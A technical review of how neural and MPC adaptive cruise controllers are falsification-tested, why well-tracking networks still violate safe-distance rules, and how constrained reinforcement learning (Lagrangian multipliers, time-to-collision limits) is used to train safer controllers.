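For each of the four controllers, the searches found at least one lead-car signal for which it failed to keep the safe distance, and one such case is enough to refute the requirement. This includes the MPC, which has an explicit distance constraint. All four had perfect records in 100 random runs, so those runs did not reveal the failures.

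Successes after the first measure how easy violations are to find. The searches found violations most often in TD3, in 41 of 120 attempts, and least often in DDPG, in 2. The MPC, the classical controller, fell between these two learned controllers with 21. In this test, whether a controller was a neural network therefore did not predict whether it was easier or harder to break than the classical one.

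The ranking also depends on the search method. Nelder–Mead makes TD3 look far worse than the MPC. With CMA-ES, 16 searches succeeded against each, although the successful ones needed an average of 31 simulations for TD3 and 102 for the MPC. An engineer using only simulated annealing would have found TD3 the safest of the four controllers, and one using only SOAR would have passed them all. Some of the differences could easily be chance, such as three successes against one in 30 attempts, but 25 against 3 is unlikely to be.

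SOAR found no violation in 120 attempts on four controllers that all have violations, so a failed search does not prove that a controller has none. Even after 30 failures on one controller, SOAR's true success rate on it could still be almost 10 percent, by the same calculation as for the random runs. On *RQ2*, a web page that accompanies the benchmark, the researchers attribute failed searches partly to the search algorithm and partly to the networks. They suggest that a neural controller's behaviour has more local minima, where a search gets stuck, and more abrupt changes.

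The MPC's falsification rate of 16 out of 30 means that a program looking for trouble, with up to 300 attempts, found some about half the time. The benchmark has no data on how often real lead cars behave in the same way, so the rate does not show how often the MPC would fail on the road.

A violation is not necessarily a collision. Falsification stops at the first negative value, so it doesn't search for the worst case. The results for the four controllers give success counts, times and numbers of simulations, but not the size of any violation, so they don't show whether TD3's 41 counterexamples were slight infringements or near-crashes. A search for collisions would need a different requirement, such as the gap always exceeding an allowance for the length of the cars.

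Some violations may also be unavoidable. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s exactly the safe distance apart, and the lead car brakes at 5 m/s². If the ego car brakes at its limit of 3 m/s² from the same instant, the margin after t seconds is 4.2t − t² metres, which turns negative after 4.2 s, so no controller could prevent the violation. If the lead car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the ego car can preserve the margin by braking fully in time. A falsification rate therefore means little without the lead car's permitted range of accelerations. Comparisons between controllers under the same range remain fair, and DDPG's two failures in 120 searches suggest that unavoidable cases were rare or hard to find.

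Cruise control is only one of the nine systems, and neither type of controller did consistently better on the others. In lane keeping, the searches found failures of the MPC in 24 to 30 of 30 attempts, depending on the method, but none of the DDPG network. In automatic parking, they found no failures of the MPC, while both networks failed at the first simulation in every attempt. Song and colleagues also tested controllers that combine an MPC with a network, a design that belongs with safety layers.

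### Searches built for neural networks

The robustness value describes only what the car does. Two lead-car signals may produce the same smallest margin while the controller's network performs quite different calculations, one of which might be close to a failure. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues made this argument in *FalsifAI* (2023; first online July 2022). *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, calls FalsifAI the first falsification method for neural controllers to use coverage, a measure of how much of a program or network the tests have exercised.

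Software testers have long tracked which lines of a program their tests reach. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is to track which neurons (the units in its layers) become active. Because a controller runs many times a second, Zhang and colleagues defined eight criteria that also take time into account. Some check whether a neuron's output exceeds a threshold at some moment, or stays above it for a given period. Others check whether the output rises or falls sharply, or keeps rising or falling over an interval.

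FalsifAI then searches in two loops. The outer loop holds a queue of lead-car signals and prioritises those that produced new activity in the network, so a signal can still be useful even if it does not cause a violation. The inner loop takes a signal from the queue and varies it to lower the robustness value, as in ordinary falsification.

The evaluation covered 18 networks for three systems: cruise control, engine fuel control and a power converter. Zhang, Lyu and Arcaini describe an earlier trial on cruise control alone in *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, in which the share of successful searches had already risen. In the full evaluation, FalsifAI clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo, but it did not always beat a simpler version that spread its attempts over the space of possible inputs and ignored the neurons. Part of the gain therefore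 comes from trying more varied signals, which would help against any controller, and the rest comes from examining the network's neurons.

In *Mosaic*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) built a simplified map of each controller's behaviour. They simulated 20,000 runs with random signals, reduced each recorded state to three numbers, and divided the range of each number into ten intervals to form a grid. They then counted how often the system moved from one cell to another, marked each cell as safe or unsafe, and refined cells that contained both safe and unsafe states. For cruise control, the maps correctly labelled 83 to 91 percent of states, depending on the controller.

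During a search, the program uses the map to estimate a signal's chance of leading to an unsafe cell within ten steps. If the chance is above 80 percent, the program keeps the signal and tries small changes to make it more dangerous. The researchers tested this on five cruise controllers: DDPG, SAC, TD3 and two imitation networks of different shapes. They compared it with purely random signals, with Breach using CMA-ES, and with a version of their own method that chose signals at random instead of using the map. The table again shows successes out of 30 for the distance requirement.

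| Controller | Random signals | Breach | Mosaic without map | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Imitation, 3 layers of 50 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Imitation, 4 layers of 30 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |

Among the three reinforcement-learning networks, TD3 is again the easiest to break and DDPG the hardest. This only weakly confirms the earlier result, because the two research teams overlap and may have used the same networks. Random signals broke TD3 in 10 of 30 searches, and the successful searches took 47 simulations on average. If the network and conditions matched those of the benchmark, longer random testing found violations that 100 runs had missed.

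As printed, the distance requirement is a gap of at least the "safe distance" plus 1.4 s times the ego car's speed. If the safe distance already includes the speed term, the required gap at 20 m/s is 66 m, and a run from MathWorks' starting gap of 40 m would fail immediately. Random signals never made DDPG violate the requirement, so "safe distance" probably means the 10 m standstill distance, which makes the rule the same as in the benchmark.

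Xie and colleagues also searched for violations of a recovery requirement, under which a gap that falls below the line must be back above it within 5 s. Any run that violates this also violates the plain distance requirement, because the gap must first have fallen below the line. For DDPG, Breach found a violation of the recovery requirement in 8 of 30 searches, but found none in 30 searches aimed at the plain requirement. Violations of the plain requirement therefore existed, but Breach found them only when it was minimising a different value.

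Mosaic's simulation counts, which average 47 to 109 per successful search on this requirement, leave out its 20,000 preparatory runs. Breach had no such preparation, and part of Mosaic's advantage might disappear if Breach could run as many simulations. Some entries in different parts of the results also share exactly the same average time and number of simulations. This suggests copying errors, so small differences between cells are weak evidence.

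In the same work, the researchers also tested ordinary driving, which helps to explain DDPG's good record. Over 100 random runs per controller, they measured the share of time steps in which the car kept a safe distance and the share in which it was within 0.2 m/s of the set speed.

| Controller | At a safe distance | At the set speed |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 97% | 65% |
| DDPG | 99% | 29% |
| SAC | 93% | 94% |
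| TD3 | 85% | 94% |
| Imitation, 3 layers of 50 | 51% | 91% |
| Imitation, 4 layers of 30 | 53% | 82% |

DDPG kept a safe distance slightly more often than the MPC but was at the set speed less than half as often. Cautious driving may therefore partly explain its resistance to falsification. However, the speed column is an imperfect measure of quality because it counts a car as off target even when it is correctly following slower traffic. The imitation networks, by contrast, held the set speed well but were too close to the car ahead about half the time.

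These shares cannot come from the same conditions as the searches; the lead-car signals, the starting positions or the distance rule must have differed. If a controller is too close in 49 percent of all time steps, at least 49 of the 100 runs must contain a violation, and a random search should find one within a few simulations. Yet 25 of 30 random searches found no violation by that same imitation network. The MPC was also unsafe in 3 percent of time steps here but had no violations in the benchmark's 100 random runs, so a random-run result depends heavily on how the testers generate the signals.

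Researchers have also tried to make falsification faster. A falsification program has to run the controller at every step of every simulation, and a large network takes longer to run than a simple formula. Shi and colleagues approximated each network with one or a few linear formulas, searched for violations with this faster stand-in, and then checked each violation on the real network. When a violation was false, they adjusted the stand-in. Their method, Synthify, also focuses on one part of a combined requirement at a time, so that it doesn't spend the whole search on a part that is easy to violate.

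The benchmark's eight systems do not include adaptive cruise control. The closest are platoons, in which a DDPG network controls several cars that drive in a line and must keep their relative distances within limits. For a platoon of four cars, the established tool PSY-TaLiRo found a safety violation in 42 percent of its attempts, and Synthify found one in every attempt. For eight cars, PSY-TaLiRo found none, while Synthify again succeeded every time. Someone using only PSY-TaLiRo would have seen all 50 attempts fail in each of ten repetitions and might have concluded that the eight-car controller was safe.

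Work on search methods has continued, but with other test cases. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) tests a neural controller that steers a car around obstacles. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of a yearly competition between falsification tools, in which the organisers check every reported counterexample. One of the eight tools, CRLFal, uses DDPG to train a network to produce inputs that break the system under test. The competition's benchmarks include neural controllers for a levitating magnet and a steam condenser, as well as a line of five cars in which a fixed algorithm drives the four followers. None of the benchmarks has a neural cruise controller, so the competition doesn't measure how much more often the newest tools would break the networks that Song, Xie and their colleagues tested.

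## Why good tracking can hide unsafe behaviour

The imitation networks that Xie and colleagues tested were at the set speed in more than 80 percent of time steps but kept a safe distance in only about half of them. Researchers have proposed several causes for this kind of mismatch, some with much stronger evidence than others.

### Low error, many collisions

The largest comparison comes from research on car-following models, which predict how a driver accelerates behind another car. The task closely resembles a cruise controller's spacing mode: the model receives the gap, its own speed and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *FollowNet*, collected about 80,000 car-following events of at least 15 s from five public datasets and kept 15 percent of them for testing. They compared five models:

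- GHR, a classical formula from traffic research, makes acceleration proportional to the speed difference and adjusts it for speed and gap.
- IDM, the intelligent driver model, is a classical formula that balances a desired speed against a desired gap.
- NN is a plain neural network with three layers.
- LSTM is a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs.
- DDPG is a network trained by reinforcement learning.

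The researchers fitted the first four models by minimising the mean squared difference between each model's gap and the human driver's. The DDPG reward also measured closeness to the human gap, but included a penalty for collisions. The table shows the mean squared gap error in m² and, for the two models that crashed, the number and share of test events with a collision. SPMD is an American trial of connected cars, and its data come in two parts.

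| Dataset | GHR | IDM | NN | LSTM | DDPG | NN collisions | LSTM collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 23.76 | 27.50 | 24.06 | 22.90 | 38.52 | 75 (4.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| SPMD, part 1 | 549.72 | 368.95 | 56.01 | 70.69 | 199.41 | 291 (11.6%) | 274 (11.0%) |
| SPMD, part 2 | 119.92 | 138.69 | 24.14 | 22.49 | 89.34 | 87 (2.4%) | 56 (1.5%) |
| Waymo | 45.52 | 39.17 | 16.79 | 13.75 | 33.91 | 10 (4.6%) | 1 (0.5%) |
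| NGSIM | 62.18 | 54.97 | 29.00 | 23.86 | 46.93 | 1 (0.3%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| Lyft | 178.01 | 104.32 | 26.06 | 25.71 | 86.98 | 0 | 0 |

Lower gap error did not mean fewer collisions. On the first part of SPMD, the plain network's typical gap error (the square root of the figure in the table) was 7.5 m and IDM's was 19 m, yet the network hit the lead car in 291 events and IDM in none. On highD, the two networks had almost the same error, but one crashed about ten times as often as the other. No model crashed on the Lyft data, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute to the large gaps in those recordings.

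Even a safety measure can make a controller that crashes look safer than one that doesn't. On the first part of SPMD, the minimum time to collision was 69.5 s for the LSTM, which crashed 274 times, and 29.7 s for IDM, which never crashed. These figures must be averages over events, because time to collision falls to zero in any crash.

DDPG had no collisions, and it had a lower error than both classical formulas on five of the six datasets. A network can therefore match fairly closely the gaps that human drivers keep without crashing, at least in a test of this size.

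*A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) later confirmed the gain in accuracy, with every learned model cutting mean squared position error by at least 26 percent compared with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Researchers have also begun to score tracking accuracy and safety together. For example, *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) uses gap error, speed error and collision rate.

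### Averages and worst moments

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, while a safety requirement applies to every moment of every run. Suppose that driving cautiously costs 0.5 reward per episode, and that driving riskily causes a violation in 1 of 500 episodes. With a penalty P for each violation, the risky policy loses P/500 per episode on average. It scores better whenever

P / 500 < 0.5, so P < 250

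With any penalty below 250, an algorithm that works perfectly will choose the risky policy. The threshold rises as violations become rarer, reaching 5,000 when they occur in 1 in 10,000 episodes. Chen, Gong and Yang give an example penalty of 3,000, which would lead the algorithm to choose the cautious policy only if the risky one caused a collision in more than 1 in 6,000 episodes.

A larger penalty for violations corrects the total reward, but it affects the controller only if a violation occurs during training. MathWorks' example trains for 500 episodes. If each episode has a 1 in 500 chance of a violation, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 500 contains one.

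Squared gap error has a similar weakness. If a human driver kept a 5 m gap in slow traffic and the model's car hits the lead car, the squared error at that moment is 25 m². That is less than half the plain network's average on the first part of SPMD, so by this measure the collision counts as better than average tracking.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not explain every failure. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers on a simplified cruise task in which the lead car holds its speed. The reward for each step was 10 × (1 − |u|), where u is the command on a scale from −1 to 1, and a collision subtracted 2,000. In 1,000 test runs each, the controllers collided in 12 to 33 percent of runs. When the researchers then changed the commands in the dangerous situations, the collisions disappeared and the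 mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

The safer behaviour therefore earned more, so a reward that favoured risk cannot explain these controllers' unsafe behaviour. Training had failed to find the safer behaviour. Crashes account for almost all of the lost reward. Before the changes, one controller crashed in 25.6 percent of runs and earned 2,440 on average. After them, it earned 3,943. If its safe runs had already earned 3,943 and each crash run had scored about −2,000, its original average would have been about 2,420, close to the measured figure.

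### When one requirement crowds out another

A reward adds scores for several goals into one number, so gains on one goal can offset losses on another. Song and colleagues report that in several of their nine systems, the learned controllers "fail to balance among multiple requirements". Speed and comfort have an advantage because they affect the reward at every step, whereas a distance penalty applies only when the gap is too short.

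Under the reward that Kresse and colleagues used, braking fully for one second, or ten commands, forgoes 100 points for gentle driving, while a collision deducts 2,000. Leaving aside the reward lost after a crash, skipping that second of braking earns more reward on average if it causes a collision less than 5 percent of the time.

In *FollowNet*, the DDPG reward covered the gap and collisions but not smoothness, and comfort suffered. On highD, the network's mean jerk was 33.4 m/s³, against 0.04 m/s³ for the LSTM. Xie and colleagues' results also look like a trade-off, since their DDPG controller kept its distance well but was rarely at the set speed, and their TD3 controller did the reverse.

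These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the controllers differ in more than their rewards. A direct test would train the same network several times, changing only the reward's weight on distance. Until someone reports such a test for cruise control, crowding out remains a plausible proposal.

### Hard braking is rare in training data

A network's weights depend most on the situations that are most common in its training data. In ordinary traffic these are steady following and gentle changes of speed, so a network can get emergency braking wrong with little effect on its average error. Recordings of human drivers make the problem worse because they contain few near-crashes and usually no crashes.

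Networks perform worse outside their training range, as Lin and colleagues found when they started their DDPG controller at much shorter gaps than it had trained on. But their test varied the starting gap and did not isolate hard braking by the lead car. Testing the claim about braking would require comparing networks trained on many such events with networks trained on few.

Adding rare situations to the training may also not be enough. Kresse and colleagues took a trained network that still collided and trained it for another 200,000 steps. To make dangerous starts less rare, they began 10 percent of the episodes close to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable. They also based the reward on the smallest distance so far in the episode, so that training would focus less on averages. They repeated the training five times and checked each run at ten stages. At every stage, the network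 still collided from some of the difficult starts.

### Small errors in closed loop

Imitation training checks the network's commands only in situations the recorded driver reached. When the network drives, its own errors determine which situation comes next. An acceleration that is 0.1 m/s² too high hardly shows in a comparison of commands, but if nothing corrects it, the car is 11 m too close after 15 s and 45 m after 30 s.

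A good controller would correct for the shrinking gap. If it reduced acceleration by 0.05 m/s² for every metre that the car was too close, the same error could leave the gap steady at 2 m too short. The network learns this correction only if its training data include cars that came too close and then recovered, and careful drivers provide few examples. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving networks, describes recordings of such recoveries as a standard remedy for accumulated error.

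The clearest evidence comes from networks that control steering as well as speed. *LaWanle* cites tests modelled on European crash-safety scenarios, in which two well-known driving networks, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89 and 93 percent of runs. It presents these as cases where good results on recorded situations did not carry over to closed loop. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measures collisions and position error every half second up to 6 s, to find where networks trained only on recorded situations diverge from those trained in closed loop.

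Chen, Zhu and colleagues repeated their highD car-following test with longer events of 30 s. The LSTM's squared error rose by about a third, from 22.90 to 31.23 m², but its collision rate rose from 0.4 to 7.1 percent. The plain network's collision rate rose from 4.0 to 8.6 percent. If the risk per second had stayed constant, both rates would have roughly doubled. The LSTM's much larger increase is consistent with accumulated error, but the longer events were also a smaller and different selection, with about 200 in the test. Both networks had also trained on gap error, which already reflects the effect of earlier commands, so the test did not isolate the effect of imitating one command at a time.

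Imitation can also blur when braking must begin. Suppose that in nearly identical situations, half of the recorded drivers braked at 3 m/s² and half had not yet braked. The command with the smallest mean squared error is 1.5 m/s² of braking, which none of them chose. Halving the braking doubles the distance the car needs to match the lead car's speed, from 67 m to 133 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s.

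On the first part of SPMD, the plain network had the lowest jerk and the most collisions of the five models, which is consistent with blurred braking. Kresse and colleagues' changes to their controllers also clustered around the last point at which braking could prevent a crash. But the output of those controllers did not vary smoothly, because they gave one command for each grid cell of about 2.5 m by 5 m/s. A network may therefore be imprecise about the braking point for reasons besides smoothness.

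### Legal but already lost

A car can satisfy the safe-distance rule when no command can prevent a crash any more. Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the losing set. If the lead car holds its speed and the ego car can brake at once, a collision is avoidable only if

gap > (closing speed)² / (2 × maximum braking)

The braking limit was 100 m/s², far beyond what any road car can achieve, so a closing speed of 20 m/s required a gap of only 2 m. With the MathWorks model's limit of 3 m/s², the same closing speed requires a gap of 67 m.

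Preventing a distance violation takes more room. Full braking also shortens the safe distance, by 4.2 m every second, so at a closing speed of c the margin above the safe distance changes by −(c − 4.2) × t + 1.5 × t² metres after t seconds. For closing speeds above 4.2 m/s, the largest loss is (c − 4.2)² / 6, and the ego car needs that much margin when it starts to brake. For an ego car at 30 m/s, this gives:

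| Lead speed | Safe distance | Gap needed to avoid a collision | Gap needed to avoid a distance violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 52 m | 4 m | 52 m |
| 20 m/s | 52 m | 17 m | 58 m |
| 15 m/s | 52 m | 38 m | 71 m |
| 10 m/s | 52 m | 67 m | 94 m |

When a car at 30 m/s follows a lead car at 10 m/s, any gap between 52 and 67 m satisfies the safe-distance rule but is too short to avoid a crash, even with full braking. Suppose a controller holds 30 m/s until the gap reaches 52 m and then brakes fully. The last chance to avoid a crash passed 0.7 s earlier, but no violation has been recorded. The car hits the lead car 3.5 s after braking begins, at a closing speed of about 9 m/s. The controller issues about 43 commands between the last chance and the crash, and none of them could have prevented it.

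This delay makes learning harder because the collision penalty arrives at the end, and training has to trace it back to a decision made before those 43 commands. With the discount of 1 percent per step that Lin and colleagues used, a penalty 43 steps away counts for only 65 percent of its value. A reward based only on the safe distance does not penalise the controller between 67 and 52 m, and the controller still receives any reward for holding the set speed.

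This cause has the firmest basis of those proposed, because lost states follow directly from the braking distance. Experiments by Kresse and colleagues also show that the delay matters for learned controllers. With starting gaps of up to 100 m, their procedure had to trace consequences over 11 or more commands to correct the failures, even with unrealistically strong brakes.

### Classical controllers fail too

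Lost states are just as dangerous for a classical controller, which can foresee a violation only within its prediction horizon. For example, the MPC in MathWorks' model predicts 3 s ahead by default. If its car is travelling at 30 m/s, 90 m behind a lead car at 10 m/s, full braking keeps the gap above the safe distance for the whole 3 s, so the controller finds a plan that satisfies its constraint. But after 3.7 s the gap falls below the safe distance, and no command can prevent this. A longer horizon would reveal the violation.

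A poor formula can also cause failures. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2025) fitted five classical models to recordings of slow traffic near Ann Arbor, Michigan. One was the optimal velocity model, which sets a target speed from the gap alone and ignores the lead car's speed. The model collided frequently in early simulations with its original formula, so the researchers replaced the formula and added a minimum distance.

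IDM's clean record in *FollowNet* calls for some caution. Its braking term is a × (s*/s)², where a is the maximum acceleration, s the gap and s* the desired gap. With a = 1 m/s², a car at a quarter of its desired gap brakes at about 16 m/s², more than an ordinary road car can manage. Unless a simulation limits the braking, IDM can avoid crashes that a real car could not. It can also avoid crashes by keeping very large gaps, which is why IDM with default settings never touched the lead car in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a simulation study of sudden braking. The researchers therefore tested settings from timid to aggressive and reported minimum gaps as well as crashes.

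Controllers that don't use learning can also trade safety against other goals. An MPC whose cost function only penalises short gaps will allow one if it improves the other terms enough. An MPC can also have a hard constraint on the gap, which a network lacks unless engineers add one. Constrained training has the same aim, and limits violations during learning.

Rare data and accumulated imitation error affect learned controllers more than classical ones, though fitted formulas also depend on recordings. In *FollowNet*, IDM and the plain network learned from the same events and minimised the same error, but only the network crashed, so the data and the averaging cannot fully explain the crashes. IDM's formula makes it brake harder as the gap closes, even at gaps that never occur in the recordings, whereas the network had to learn that response from examples.

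## Training the controller to be safe

If a reward lets a network sacrifice following distance for speed or comfort, one remedy is to change the training objective. In *Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier learned cruise controllers struggled with safety mainly because training maximised a single reward, and that safety should instead constrain every update of the policy. This diagnosis can't explain every failure, since the controllers of Kresse and colleagues crashed even though their reward already favoured safer driving. But it has led to a distinct family of training methods, several of which researchers have tried on cruise control.

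### From a penalty to a limit

The simplest way to include safety in training is a fixed penalty, such as the 3,000 points that Chen, Gong and Yang deducted for a collision. The engineer has to guess how much weight to give safety relative to everything else, without knowing how often violations will occur. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues call such a penalty a soft constraint, because it cannot guarantee safety and depends heavily on the design of the reward.

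Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate. At each step the simulator returns a reward and also a cost, for example 1 if the car is too close and 0 if it is not. Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Autopilot*, state the problem as follows:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t × R_t ]

subject to E[ Σ γ^t × C_t ] ≤ b

R_t and C_t are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and b is the limit. E is the average over all runs the policy could produce.

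The most common solution, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), puts a price λ on the cost, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. If J_R and J_C are the two averages above, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

J_R − λ × (J_C − b)

and adjusts the price as it goes along:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η × (J_C − b))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. A fixed penalty is the same scheme with λ frozen.

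Take again the risky policy that earns 0.5 more reward per run than a cautious one but causes a violation in 1 of 500 runs. A run with a violation costs 1, and the limit b is 0.001, or one violation in 1,000 runs. With η = 1,000 and a current price of 100, one update under the risky policy gives

λ_new = 100 + 1,000 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 101

At this penalty weight the risky policy still scores better, so training keeps it and the weight continues to rise. Once the weight passes the break-even value of 250, the cautious policy scores better. It commits no violations, so each update lowers the weight by 1 until the risky policy wins again. The weight ends up hovering around 250 without anyone having to guess that value, but the average number of violations settles at the limit rather than below it.

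In practice the algorithm has to estimate the average violation rate from a few runs. If each update uses ten runs of the risky policy, 98 percent of the updates include no violation and lower the penalty weight by 1. Most of the others include one violation, which puts the estimated rate at 0.1 and raises the weight by 99.

Such jumps can make training unstable. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compared a new method with versions of PPO and DDPG that use a multiplier on vehicle tracking tasks. For both PPO and DDPG, the tracking cost and the share of unsafe behaviour oscillated throughout training, because a fast-growing multiplier magnified the changes to the policy. When the researchers varied the multiplier's starting value between 4 and 6, PPO's tracking cost rose without a significant gain in safety. They trained every model with a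 single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

One way to steady the multiplier is to treat its adjustment as a control problem. The update above corresponds to the integral part of a PID controller, and a PID version adds the proportional and derivative parts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compared both with a multiplier based on active disturbance rejection control, a method that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. In a benchmark task, a simulated car earns reward by driving in a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses a wall. The ordinary multiplier earned the highest reward but had 496 violations. The PID version had 320, and the new method had 132, almost three quarters fewer than the ordinary multiplier.

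### A limit on time to collision

Zhao and colleagues applied constrained training to cruise control. Their controller, SFRL-ACC (safety-first reinforcement learning), receives the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and outputs a desired speed for the next 0.1 s step. A PID controller turns that speed into throttle and brake commands. Each step with a time to collision below 4 s adds a set amount to a safety total, and a collision adds another amount. The limit on the total is 1. The reward penalises speed error and acceleration, adds a bonus for completing the route, and also subtracts the safety amounts, so the design combines a penalty with a limit.

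Time to collision is a sensible warning of slow traffic ahead. The 4 s threshold leaves enough room to prevent a crash by braking at 3 m/s² for any closing speed up to 24 m/s. At 20 m/s, for example, the penalty starts at 80 m. But a car that follows 5 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision and receives no penalty. Training discourages tailgating only to the extent that it leads to collisions or short times to collision later in the run.

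SFRL-ACC uses projected constrained policy optimisation instead of a rising penalty. The algorithm first works out how far the policy can move before the collected driving data stop being a reliable guide. If every policy within that range meets the cost limit, it raises the reward. If only some do, it raises the reward and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If none does, it updates the policy only to lower the cost. The prediction is a linear approximation, so the actual cost after an update can still exceed the limit.

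The researchers trained the controller in the CARLA simulator, on an urban highway with a set speed of 16 m/s (58 km/h). Each of the 2,000 updates used 2,048 steps of driving, about 114 hours in total. Early on, the car collided in almost every run. The cost fluctuated around 400 between updates 100 and 500, and fell below the limit only after about 1,200 updates.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the trained network with one MPC in three situations, with six sets of ten runs in each situation. In the table, a violation is a time to collision below 4 s. They show the violation counts in charts and describe them in words.

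| Situation | SFRL-ACC | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Steady following | no violations, smoother speed | no violations, larger swings in speed |
| Lead car brakes suddenly | slows within 0.2 to 0.3 s, no violations | slows after a marked delay, a few violations |
| Another car cuts in | slows as the lane change begins, no violations | slows dozens of steps later, more violations than under braking |

The network also had lower peak acceleration than the MPC in the braking and cut-in tests, and used less fuel in all three situations. On these results, it did better on safety, comfort and economy.

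The comparison cannot separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of learning in general, because it includes no network trained with the same reward but without the limit. The MPC is also a weak baseline, since it reacts dozens of 0.1 s steps late, a delay of more than two seconds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this delay to the MPC's long computing time and to errors in its model, whereas the MPCs in the 2026 timing tests needed 13 to 38 ms per command.

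The peer reviewers' published comments on *Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* cover some of the same points. One reviewer asked for a clearer account of how the researchers had tuned the MPC and noted that they had not analysed or demonstrated the controller's stability and robustness. Another pointed out that the "experiments" were simulations. The first reviewer accepted the revised version.

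Zhao and colleagues say their cruise controller is the first trained by deep reinforcement learning to reach a collision rate of zero. But the DDPG model in *FollowNet*, trained with a fixed penalty, had already followed recorded cars without a collision in 2023. Also, after 60 runs without a failure in one situation, the true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as almost 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

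### A minimum time gap on German motorways

Selvaraj and colleagues did include a network without the constraint. They wanted a controller that drives like its owner, but never closer than a time gap of 1 s. From the highD recordings they took car-following data and sorted each driver's actions into three styles. Aggressive drivers aim for a time gap of 1 s or less, normal drivers for about 1.5 s and conservative drivers for 1.8 s or more. For each style, one network learned to predict the human driver's acceleration. A second network then learned to drive with SAC and a multiplier. Its reward was highest when it matched the predicted acceleration smoothly, and its cost counted steps with too short a time gap. (The printed formula counts time gaps above the threshold, presumably a misprint.)

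During training, the limit mattered mainly for the aggressive style. Drivers of the normal and conservative styles rarely come within 1 s of the car ahead, so for these styles the algorithm gave most weight to the reward. For the aggressive style, the cost kept a permanent weight and the reward stayed lower. Without the constraint, the aggressive version let the time gap become unsafe. On recordings left out of training, the network's acceleration typically differed from the predicted human acceleration by 0.282 m/s² for the aggressive style, 0.043 m/s² for the normal and 0.013 m/s² for the conservative.

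This is the most direct evidence that a constraint changes how a cruise controller drives, though Selvaraj and colleagues illustrate it with one drive per style and give no violation rates. They write that the aggressive version kept a time gap of around 1 s without breaking the limit, but they also describe it braking smoothly once the gap drops below the limit, so the gap apparently did fall below it for short periods.

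The design limits how quickly braking can build up, a weakness that ordinary motorway driving rarely exposes. For comfort, the acceleration may change by at most 0.24 m/s² per 0.08 s step, so the car needs about 1.3 s to go from zero to its full braking of 4 m/s². If it is following at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m and the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² to a standstill, the slow build-up reduces the gap by about 20 m, even if both cars start to brake at the same instant. If the ego car starts 0.4 s late, the cars collide.

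### Thresholds and weights that adapt

Other researchers have kept a single reward but made it respond to traffic. *SAINT-ACC* (Das and Won, 2021) uses two learning agents. One controls the gap to the lead car. The other adjusts the reward's safety threshold, the time to collision below which a situation counts as dangerous, according to the surrounding traffic. Traffic efficiency, safety and comfort carry equal weight in the reward, so safety remains a soft constraint.

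Das and Won found that increasing safety slowed traffic when the threshold was fixed, but that an adaptive threshold improved both safety and traffic speed. This makes sense if no single threshold suits both light and dense traffic. But an agent that sets the threshold can also raise its reward by relaxing the definition of danger, so a fair test has to judge every controller by the same fixed standard. Zhao and colleagues consider the test scenarios in *SAINT-ACC* far too simple.

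Selvaraj, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *An ML-aided Reinforcement Learning Approach for Challenging Vehicle Maneuvers*, adapted the reward weights instead. A classifier uses the time to collision, the road condition and the traffic situation to set how much time gap, tyre slip and comfort count in the reward of a DDPG controller. On a slippery road, for example, stability can take priority. The controller was within its desired range of time gaps 69 percent of the time when the lead car changed lanes and 78 percent when another car cut in, compared with 15 and 45 percent for the alternatives. The researchers treat this range as a measure of road use, and time outside it may mean that the car was too far back or too close, so the figures alone are weak evidence about safety.

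### What a limit on the average allows

The constraint applies to the average over all runs, so a controller can meet it and still crash. With a cost of 1 per crash and a limit of 0.01, one run in 100 may end in a collision. Selvaraj and colleagues set their limit at 0.1. Their formula uses a discounted sum, so this limit permits one step below 1 s at the start of every tenth run. If the limit is instead read as a share of steps, the controller may spend a tenth of all driving time below 1 s. An engineer could set the limit to zero, but a violation too rare to occur in training would still add nothing to the estimated cost.

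Discounting loosens the limit further. Zhao and colleagues used γ = 0.99 per step, so by the formula a violation 30 s into a run counts only 5 percent as much as one at the start. If each step below 4 s adds 1 to the cost, the car could spend about two seconds below that threshold 30 s into every run and still meet a limit of 1.

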